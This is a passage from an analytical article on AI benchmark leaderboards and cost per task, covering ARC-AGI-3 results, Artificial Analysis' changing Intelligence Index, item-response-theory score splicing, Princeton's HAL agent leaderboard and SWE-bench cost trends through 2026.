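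All twelve runs broke the $10,000 cap, the cheapest by more than $7,000. They also cost far more than human testers, whom ARC Prize had paid about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Some amateur entries came much closer to the human cost. ARC Prize's community leaderboard includes a coding agent by Sergey Rodionov that builds a working model of each game in Python and plans with it. In July 2026, it scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 per game. However, Rodionov reported the score himself, and anyone could study those games in advance.

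Astra's successors and rivals caught up within weeks. In October and November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, although ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness used for each score. Smaller models scored much lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

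## Composite index sites that publish cost per task

A composite index averages several benchmarks, so its owner can replace one that has become too easy and keep publishing the index. A single benchmark such as ARC-AGI-1 doesn't have this option. Artificial Analysis has replaced so many tests in its Intelligence Index that scores from 2025 and late 2026 are based on almost entirely different tasks, and the costs have changed along with the tests.

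### What goes into the Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories of equal weight.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
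| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
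| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Most of these scores measure the share of tasks, or of their requirements, that a model gets right. AA-Briefcase uses a different method because a business report has no single correct version. Artificial Analysis has a panel of language models check each submission against a list of requirements and compare pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation. It converts the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Claude Opus 5's July rating of 1,720 becomes 0.61.

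The weights are a matter of judgment, and they can hide real changes. AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers, one for accuracy and one for how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5's accuracy was 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher. Accuracy had a weight of 8% at the time and the hallucination component 4%, so the gain and the loss were both 0.56 points and cancelled out. The change would be an improvement for someone who checks every answer, but probably not for someone who relies on the answers unchecked.

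A single leaderboard entry can also include answers from more than one model. Anthropic's safety filters stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some prompts, and an evaluator can either count these as failures or pass them to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis passed roughly 8% of its index's tasks to Opus 4.8.

### How the site averages cost

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis described cost per task as the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. By August, its charts showed a weighted average instead:

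$$\text{index cost per task}=\sum_k w_k c_k$$

Here *w* is an evaluation's weight and *c* its average cost per task. The two methods can give very different answers. In version 5.0.1, AA-Omniscience supplies 58% of the tasks and AA-Briefcase under 2%, although each has a weight of 15%. In July, Artificial Analysis estimated that one AA-Briefcase task cost $17.79 for Opus 5. With today's task counts, that evaluation would add about $0.31 to a simple average and $2.67 to a weighted one. The weighted average is better for a cost-score chart because it matches how the site calculates scores, but it isn't what a customer would pay for an average task from the pool.

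Cache use also has a large effect on cost per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September with cache reads at $0.25 per million tokens, down from $1 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that it cost $3.76 per task and would have cost about $5.16 at the old cache price. The $1.40 difference, at 75 cents saved per million tokens, means that the model read nearly 1.9 million cached tokens per task. It also produced about 1.7 times as much output as Fable 5, so its cost per task was 20% higher despite the cheaper cache.

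Fable 5's cost per task went from $3.25 in June to $2.75 in July and $3.14 in September, while its input and output prices stayed at $10 and $50 per million tokens. The site's live cache measurements are presumably one reason for these changes. Opus 5's cost per task rose from $2.03 in July to $2.34 in September.

### The frontier in July 2026

Artificial Analysis plots the index against cost per task, draws a Pareto line and shades the upper left as the "most attractive quadrant". The table below gives ten points from the summer of 2026. Most of the costs come from a 17 July announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026).

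| Model | Score | Cost per task | Undominated among these ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | $0.028 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | $0.26 | No |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $2.03 | Yes |
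| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | No |

These scores belong to version 4.1 of the index, which was in use from June until 6 August. DeepSeek dated V4 Flash 31 July, and Willison describes a chart that includes V4 Flash and both of the newest Claude models. There is a small chance that V4 Flash's score came from version 4.1.1, the 6 August patch, which replaced the language models that grade some of the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point, though Opus 5 went from 61 to 63.

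Opus 5 costs 72 times as much per task as V4 Flash and scores 11 points more. The cost of each extra point varies widely along the frontier. GPT-5.6 Luna scores one point more than V4 Flash at 7.5 times the cost, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scores five points more than Grok 4.5 at a little over three times the cost. GPT-5.5 is on the frontier only because it costs five cents less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores four points more.

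Effort settings also affect which models are on the frontier. Opus 5 was on it at maximum effort, but at lower settings it fell just behind the GPT-5.6 models, which were better options for buyers who didn't need Opus 5's best score.

The index version hadn't changed since June, so scores at a fixed budget are comparable. The best score for $0.04 or less rose from 44 to 50, the best for about $1 from 55 to 59, and the best available for about $2 from 56 to 61. The whole frontier therefore moved up by similar amounts in roughly six weeks. Two dates are too few to show whether progress is accelerating.

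The cost per task of a score of 59 or more fell fivefold in about two months. Before GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in July, the cheapest model with such a score was Fable 5, at $2.75. GPT-5.6 Sol brought the cost down to $1.04, and on 2 September Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at $0.55, the lowest for any model at that level. The fall is slightly overstated because the August patch made 59 a little easier to reach.

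### The frontier under version 5

In mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked just behind Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which dominates Carbon because it scored slightly higher and cost about 17% less per task. At the cheaper end, Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 at its maximum setting, for a third of the cost.

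The dollar amounts are much higher than in the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model at a score of 50 and $10.85 per task, presumably under version 5. In September it had scored 66 at $3.76 per task. Its token prices hadn't changed, so the new tests must account for most or all of the difference. AA-Briefcase, which joined the index in September, cost $22.30 per task for Fable 5. At a weight of 15%, it would add $3.35 to that model's average cost, more than its entire average in June.

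Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 for cache reads, each 20% below the price of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 would cost about $8.70 per task if it used as many tokens as its predecessor, but it may well use more or fewer.

Artificial Analysis' November comparison lists the cheapest models, K2 Horizon and Command A+, at $0.00. If a model really is free to use, it can't be plotted on a logarithmic cost axis, and no paid model can dominate it, however badly it scores.

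### Why scores from different versions don't join up

A reader who wanted a frontier from 2024 onwards might simply collect old index scores and plot them in order. The site's version history shows why this fails. It lists no individual changes for versions 1.0 to 2.0, which cover January 2024 to early August 2025, but these are the changes since:

| Version | From | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
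| 2.1 and 2.2 | August 2025 | IFBench (following instructions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), AA-LCR (long documents) | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | — |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (professional work), AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Earlier versions of these three, IFBench |
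| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |

Version 5.0 includes none of the ten evaluations from version 3.0, although it has successors to Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Many were removed because they had become saturated. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 as a shift from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks. In September, the company brought forward some of the changes it had planned for version 5.

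Each change moves the scores of models that haven't changed. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3.0, according to Aigazine, and led version 4.0 with 51. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June. A week later, the model scored 60 under version 4.1.

Models lost different numbers of points between versions 4.0 and 4.1, so adding the same number to every 4.1 score would not recover the 4.0 scores. The version 4.0 scores below come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 7 June, and the version 4.1 scores come from the 16 June announcement.

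| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | 11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 12 |

Version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks. Scores fell least for the two strongest models and more for the three open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi. DeepSeek's model was among the cheapest on the chart. A series that combined scores from before and after the June 2026 version change would therefore show cheap models falling behind, even though only the tests had changed.

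### Item response theory

Examiners faced the same problem long before AI developers did. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has new questions every year, yet its scores remain comparable. The statistical method behind this is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. For AI models, it gives the chance of success on a task as

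$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty and *a* is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the test separates models just below that level from models just above it. Taking logits of both sides gives *a*(*θ* − *d*), so the method treats equal steps in capability as equal steps in logits on any one test.

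Suppose that a site replaces one test with a harder one, that both have a slope of 0.1, and that the old test has a difficulty of 100. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | — |
| B | 95% | 27% |
| C | — | 50% |

A and C took different tests, but their capabilities can be compared through B, which took both. B's 95% on the old test is a logit of about 3, which puts its capability 30 units above that test's difficulty of 100, at 130. Its 27% on the new test is a logit of about −1, so the new test's difficulty is 10 units above B's capability, at 140. C succeeds half the time on the new test, so its capability is also 140. A's 73% on the old test puts it at 110, well below C, even though A has the higher raw score. In practice the slopes are unknown too, and estimating them takes several models with results on both tests.

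The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, because adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Vyas reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Results from 37 benchmarks determine the other values. By late 2026, the index covered 240 models. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* puts that small model at 143 and the leader at 173.

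*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index. The method doesn't assume how capability grows over time or with training compute, so it can be used to test whether growth has changed pace. Epoch has used the index to argue that progress sped up in 2024, and to estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This is separate from the cost of running a model, which a cost-score frontier tracks.

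Artificial Analysis now also publishes a scale of this kind, the Progress Index, alongside its Intelligence Index. It describes the Progress Index as an item-response estimate that allows comparisons between models released years apart.

### What the spliced scales assume

A single number per model summarises skills that don't always improve together. In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 were three points apart under version 4.0 and nine apart under version 4.1. If both versions had measured one underlying ability, the gap should have stayed fairly small. Some of the apparent change in general capability on a spliced scale may come from the tests' shift towards agentic work.

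The method also assumes that a test stays equally hard. If its questions leak into training data, newer models score higher on the test without being more capable, and their index scores rise too. datamager, a blogger who built an index from Artificial Analysis' old leaderboards, tried to limit this error by fixing the scores of old models and fitting new tests around them. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, o1 scores 1,200 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900. Because the old scores are fixed, their stability isn't evidence that they are accurate. As a more useful check, datamager re-measured old models on a new set of tests and got scores within 1% of the originals, whereas one version change had moved Artificial Analysis' published scores by 30% on average. But a new model that has seen the questions would still score too high.

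Every splice needs models with results on both the old and new tests. Artificial Analysis still runs some retired tests on new models, including GPQA Diamond, IFBench and τ³-Banking. The number of shared tests depends as much on which tests it chooses to keep running as on which are saturated. In the summer of 2026, datamager forecast that τ³-Banking and SciCode would remain useful past 2028, but Artificial Analysis had dropped both from the index by the end of October.

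The shape of the curve matters most when judging whether progress has accelerated. Another curve could fit the same results about as well as the logistic but stretch or compress the top of the scale, so steady progress on one scale might look like acceleration on the other. A commenter under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fairly calls the index "an abstract number". The estimates also have wide margins. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of about seven points, or a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

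### Estimated and revised scores

Some index scores are estimates rather than the results of a full test. Artificial Analysis labels these "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)", and the label still appeared in its *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Gemma 4 12B* comparison under version 4.3.2. Raschka, who copies index scores into a gallery of model architectures, warns that model pages may still show estimates under version 5.0. Older models are especially likely to have estimated scores, so the early part of a long-term trend relies on the least reliable scores. Anyone who copies the scores without their labels can't tell which ones to exclude.

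Vals AI, another company that tests models, also publishes cost per task, but its current leaderboard is no easier to use as a historical record. Vyas, who combines Vals results with the Intelligence Index and ARC-AGI-2, notes that Vals adds models, removes older ones and revises scores as it reruns its benchmarks. When Vals removes a model, Vyas keeps its last known score, so the composite table can mix results from different snapshots. Tracking the frontier over time would require saved copies of the Vals leaderboard, each with scores and costs from the same day.

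### Cost over time at a fixed capability

Artificial Analysis charts cost per task at fixed capability thresholds, which it takes from the Progress Index. Companion charts track output price, speed and time per task. The company's co-founder estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of his talk. This range is very wide, from less than fivefold a year (tenfold over 18 months) to ten thousandfold a year (a hundredfold in six months, if that pace continued).

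Item response theory puts the thresholds on a consistent scale, but it doesn't adjust the costs. The chart's vertical axis shows the cost per Intelligence Index task, and those tasks have become longer and more expensive. If an old model's cost came from the tests in use when it was released and a new model's came from version 5, the chart would understate how much cheaper a given capability had become. The error could be large, since Fable 5.1's listed cost nearly tripled in under three months though its token prices didn't change. Rerunning old models on the new tests would solve this, but only while their developers keep them available.

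## Agentic coding and task-completion leaderboards

The tests that raised the cost of the Intelligence Index in 2026 are mostly agent tasks, and an agent's cost varies far more than a chatbot's. A chatbot usually reads a question once and answers it, whereas an agent's model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. One agent may finish a task in 10 turns while another needs 100.

### Turns, caching and failed runs

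Suppose a run starts with *B* tokens of instructions and every turn adds *a* tokens. Over *n* turns, the model reads this many tokens:

$$T_{\text{in}}=nB+a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, which makes long runs much more expensive than short ones. The table below uses invented sizes of 5,000 tokens for the instructions and 2,000 more per turn, and applies the Claude Haiku 4.5 prices from the earlier example. It leaves out the cost of output.

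| Turns | Tokens read | Input cost without a cache | Input cost with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7 million | $0.73 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 2.7 million | $2.70 | $0.39 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | $10.40 | $1.27 |

After 50 turns the conversation is about 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.7 million because it rereads the conversation every turn. Caching makes each rereading cost a tenth as much, which cuts the input cost of the 50-turn run by a factor of seven. Even with caching, the input cost grows faster than the number of turns, and going from 50 turns to 100 more than triples it.

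Failed runs also cost money. An agent that gets stuck may keep trying until it reaches a limit, and every attempt to recover lengthens the conversation. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists an extreme case on its 50-task programming board, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, where one agent built on OpenAI's o3 cost $585.71 and solved none of the tasks. Cost and score can also vary widely between runs of an identical set-up. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 on the same board cost about $913 and $1,790, and their scores differed by 14 points.

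For years, most coding leaderboards did not account for cost. In *SWE-Effi*, Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) criticised them for reporting only accuracy and proposed measures of how well coding agents perform with limited resources.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HAL is the largest attempt to measure cost and accuracy together across different kinds of agent work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The average run cost $1.84, but costs varied widely between benchmarks. Testing one agent cost about $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, which covers data analysis, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the latter because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

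Among the nine models, Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, more than any other model, followed by GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort with four each. DeepSeek R1 was on none of the nine frontiers, although its developer was known for low prices.

Princeton University's *HAL* has since added more models and now includes 26,597 runs, according to its front page. The table below shows the upper part of each benchmark's frontier, mostly using the top three agents on that page. An agent in the top three that costs less than every agent above it must be on the plain Pareto frontier. Each cost is for one run of the whole benchmark.

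| Benchmark | What the agent does | Top of the frontier | Cheaper frontier points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Multi-step web research | o3, 38.8%, $15 | o4-mini (low), 28.1%, $9 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results of published papers | Claude Opus 4.5, 77.8%, $87 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.2%, $68; DeepSeek V3.1, 20.0%, $13 |
| GAIA | Questions that need search and tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74.5%, $178 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high), 64.2%, $122; o4-mini (low), 58.2%, $73; o4-mini (high), 54.5%, $59; DeepSeek V3, 36.4%, $5 |
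| Online Mind2Web | Tasks on live websites | GPT-5, 42.3%, $171 | — |
| SciCode | Code for scientific problems | o4-mini (low), 9.2%, $1.74 | — |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | o3, 33.3%, $12 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high), 30.4%, $7 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes to real software | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high), 72%, $464 | o4-mini (low), 54%, $259; o4-mini (high), 50%, $248; GPT-5, 46%, $163; Claude Haiku 4.5 (high), 44%, $65; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 24%, $5 |
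| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | o4-mini (high), 56%, $11 | — |
| USACO | Competition programming | GPT-5, 69.1%, $117 | o4-mini (high), 64.8%, $77; o4-mini (low), 53.1%, $25 |

The cheaper GAIA points come from an earlier copy of HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page, so newer models may have displaced some of them. A dash means the top three included no cheaper frontier point, though there may be one further down.

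HAL marks fewer agents as Pareto-optimal because it applies the stricter test that allows random mixtures. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it marks three of the six in the table. On CORE-Bench Hard, the *Claude Code* page leaves Sonnet 4.5 off the frontier because a user who sent three-quarters of the tasks to Opus 4.5 and the rest to DeepSeek V3.1 would score about 63% for $68, one point more than Sonnet 4.5 at the same cost.

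The gap is starkest on SciCode, where an o3 agent with tools cost 64 times as much as an o4-mini agent without tools, though both scored 9.2%.

Higher reasoning effort often failed to improve scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher settings of the same model in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting scored no better in 21 of them. The abstract describes higher effort as reducing accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Many of the differences could also be due to chance, since a single run on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. The "high" setting for Claude models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result may not hold for 2026 models, which reason at much greater length.

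The frontier also changes if tokens replace dollars on the horizontal axis. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one, CORE-Bench Hard. It used tokens fairly efficiently, but its price kept it off more of the dollar frontiers. OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% since its release, which moved o3 along the dollar axis without changing its capabilities.

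HAL's dollar figures have a serious flaw for coding agents. According to the notes on *SWE-bench Verified Mini* and *CORE-Bench Hard*, they leave out caching discounts, even though the SWE-Agent harness uses a cache. The calculation above suggests that this could overstate the cost of long runs several times over, and it inflates the cost more for agents that take many short turns than for agents that take a few long ones.

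The newest models in HAL's data date from November 2025. Princeton University has stopped adding models while its researchers work on measuring reliability, so HAL doesn't cover 2026. Over the roughly ten months it covers, the top of the SWE-bench Verified Mini frontier moved more than the cheap end. The best score rose from 54% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025) to 72% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September). The cheapest frontier point was still Gemini 2.0 Flash, also released in February. But HAL tested few new models at that price, so its chart may miss movement at the cheap end.

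### When only the harness changes

HAL's best-known harness comparison is on Online Mind2Web, where the SeeAct harness running GPT-5 cost $171 and the Browser-Use harness running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, with only two points between their scores. Part of the ninefold cost difference comes from the different models.

CORE-Bench Hard allows a cleaner comparison. HAL first tested models on it with CORE-Agent, a harness built for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, later submitted a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages list four models that ran with both harnesses.

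| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8%, $97 | 62.2%, $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9%, $50 | 46.7%, $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |

For Opus 4.5, the new harness nearly doubled the score and halved the cost. After HAL's team corrected grading errors by hand, the score rose further, to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

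The harness can even determine whether a newer model looks better or worse than the one it replaced. With CORE-Agent, Anthropic's flagship seems to have got worse between August and November 2025, falling from 51% with Opus 4.1 to 42% with Opus 4.5. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher than Opus 4.1 and cost about a quarter as much. A frontier built on one harness can therefore miss or exaggerate an advance, depending on which models the harness suits.

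HAL also has a generalist harness that works on several benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, the specialised harnesses scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the generalist was usually cheaper. For example, HAL's *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* page reports that GPT-4.1 scored 33% for $107 with CORE-Agent and 22% for $58 with the generalist. On GAIA, the generalist did better. All five agents on the frontier in the earlier *GAIA Benchmark* page used it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort scored 64% with it and 36% with a specialised research harness, at almost the same cost.

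### A year of SWE-bench with one harness

SWE-bench, which HAL's small board samples, measures whether an agent can fix real problems that users reported in open-source software. The agent submits a code change, which is graded by running tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that human reviewers checked, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still puts their error rate at 5–10%.

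Developers usually report scores with their own harnesses. To compare the models themselves, SWE-bench created a "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model uses the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and has only a command line. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for nearly all of the 88 entries on its own *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard and gives the average cost per task for most of them. The entries start with models from 2025 and end on 1 September 2026, when Vals AI stopped testing new models because scores were so high.

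The table below groups the models by release date, because the board doesn't date each run. Every entry in it used mini-SWE-agent.

| Models released by | Best score up to $0.05 per task | Best score at any cost |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 60.8% (GPT-5 Mini, $0.05) | 70.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, $0.81) |
| December 2025 | 60.8% (same) | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, $0.77) |
| Early June 2026 | 74.0% (MiMo V2.5 Pro, $0.02) | 88.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, $1.92) |
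| 1 September 2026 | 93.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.04) | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5, $1.29) |

Over the year, the best score for five cents or less rose by 32 percentage points, and the top score at any cost rose by 27. In logits, the top score rose more, by 2.6 against 2.1. Progress on both accelerated on either scale. The best score for five cents or less did not rise in the first three months, then rose by 13 points over the next five months and by 19 in the three months to September 2026. The top score rose by 8 points in those last three months, slightly faster per month than in either earlier period, and much faster when measured in logits.

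That is some of the best evidence for acceleration at both ends of a frontier, because the tasks and the harness stayed the same. However, the tasks come from public projects whose fixes are online, so newer models may have seen more of the answers in training. Scores above 95% are also hard to interpret when some of the tasks are faulty.

The fall in cost was much larger than either rise in score. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% at $0.77 per task. By September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 88.8% at about one cent. The board rounds to whole cents, so the cost of matching Gemini 3 Pro fell by a factor of roughly 50 to 150.

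By then the frontier was very flat. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 96.4% for $0.10, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% for $1.29. Claude Opus 5 cost about 13 times as much and solved three more of the 500 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

Token counts on the same board show that a model's name is a poor guide to its cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, but it used 5.9 million tokens per task and cost $2.19, more than Opus 5, while scoring 17 points less. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Opus 5 each used about 1.1 million tokens per task, but Opus 5 cost more than 100 times as much. V4 Flash cost only about a cent per million tokens, so much of its low cost must come from cheap cached input.

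A few models also appear with a commercial harness:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6%, $1.92 | 85.8%, $0.67 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6%, $1.36 | 76.4%, $0.65 (Codex) |

The commercial harnesses cut the cost by half or more but scored three to six points lower. Claude Code had raised scores sharply on CORE-Bench Hard, so a harness that helps on one benchmark may not help on another. Different default effort settings may explain part of the difference here.

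### Coding and agent boards in late 2026

Newer leaderboards use harder tasks. Vals AI's *IOI* tests models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. On 12 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% at $5.31 per test, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.9% at $1.26. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% but cost more than Argon.

Successive models from the same developer had become both better and cheaper on this board. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 91.2% at $7.98, so GPT-6.1 Sol gained almost six points at less than a sixth of the cost. OpenAI had halved token prices between the two, and the remaining saving, roughly threefold, came from using fewer tokens. Anthropic's Opus line went from 84.3% at $16.48 with Opus 5 to 95.1% at $5.26 with Opus 5.5, while its list price fell by only a fifth. Most of the savings for both developers therefore came from using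 fewer tokens rather than from lower prices.

SlopCodeBench tests whether an agent can keep extending its own code as new requirements arrive, without the code becoming a mess. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints between them. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page gives the cost per checkpoint and three pass rates. The core rate counts only the main tests, the isolated rate requires all of a checkpoint's tests to pass, and the strict rate is the hardest of the three. These are the first four entries:

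| Model, effort and harness | Cost per checkpoint | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium, Claude Code | $0.99 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium, Codex | $1.33 | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high, Codex | $3.84 | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high, Codex | $3.87 | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |

Which of the four agents are on the frontier depends on which pass rate is used, and so on how finished the code has to be. On the core rate, Opus 5.5 dominates the other three. On the isolated rate, GPT-5.6 Sol is also on the frontier. On the strict rate, the frontier consists of Opus 5.5 and both versions of GPT-6 Astra.

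Artificial Analysis launched a Coding Agent Index in May 2026. Each entry is a model with a particular harness and effort setting. The company averages the cost of three attempts at each task, successful or not, and gives the index's three benchmarks equal weight. It warns on its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page that many people use these agents through subscriptions, so they don't pay the listed cost.

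Costs varied widely in the first results. Composer 2.5, a model from the company behind the Cursor code editor, came third with 62 points at $0.07 to $0.44 per task, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Cursor Composer 2.5 Claims Third on Coding Agent Index*. The two models above it, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, cost $4.10 and $4.82. Around June, a comparison by the website Amplifying gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 77.2 at $4.62 and GPT-5.5 65.3 at $4.33.

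The tasks changed too quickly to conclude that the top of the frontier was rising while its cost stayed level. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists seven updates in the index's first six months. The component for writing code changed from SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA to DeepSWE in June, to FrontierCode in October and to a new version of FrontierCode in November. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 2.1 to 4.0 to 4.1, with a different set of tasks in 4.0. The third component, questions about existing code, kept its name until October, but Artificial Analysis revised its grading in four of the seven updates. The November update also changed how the company estimates caching, so neither scores nor costs are comparable over the whole period.

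Other leaderboards also report cost. Epoch AI collects results from CursorBench, which uses tasks from real Cursor sessions and lists the score, cost, tokens and number of steps at each effort level. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* plots accuracy against spending across several environments. Arena, best known for preference ratings, now shows what its users' agent tasks cost.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard of 122 professional tasks, lists output tokens but not dollar costs. Kimi 3.1 Pro Max and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of the tasks, but Kimi used 8.5 million output tokens and Claude used 21.5 million. That suggests Kimi cost less, but output is only part of an agent's bill, and the costs can't be compared without knowing how many times each model reread its context.

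### Cost per attempt and cost per solved task

All the costs above are averages per attempt, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. A buyer may care more about the cost of each task that the agent actually solves. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the cost per solved task is

$$\text{cost per solved task}=\frac{c}{p}$$

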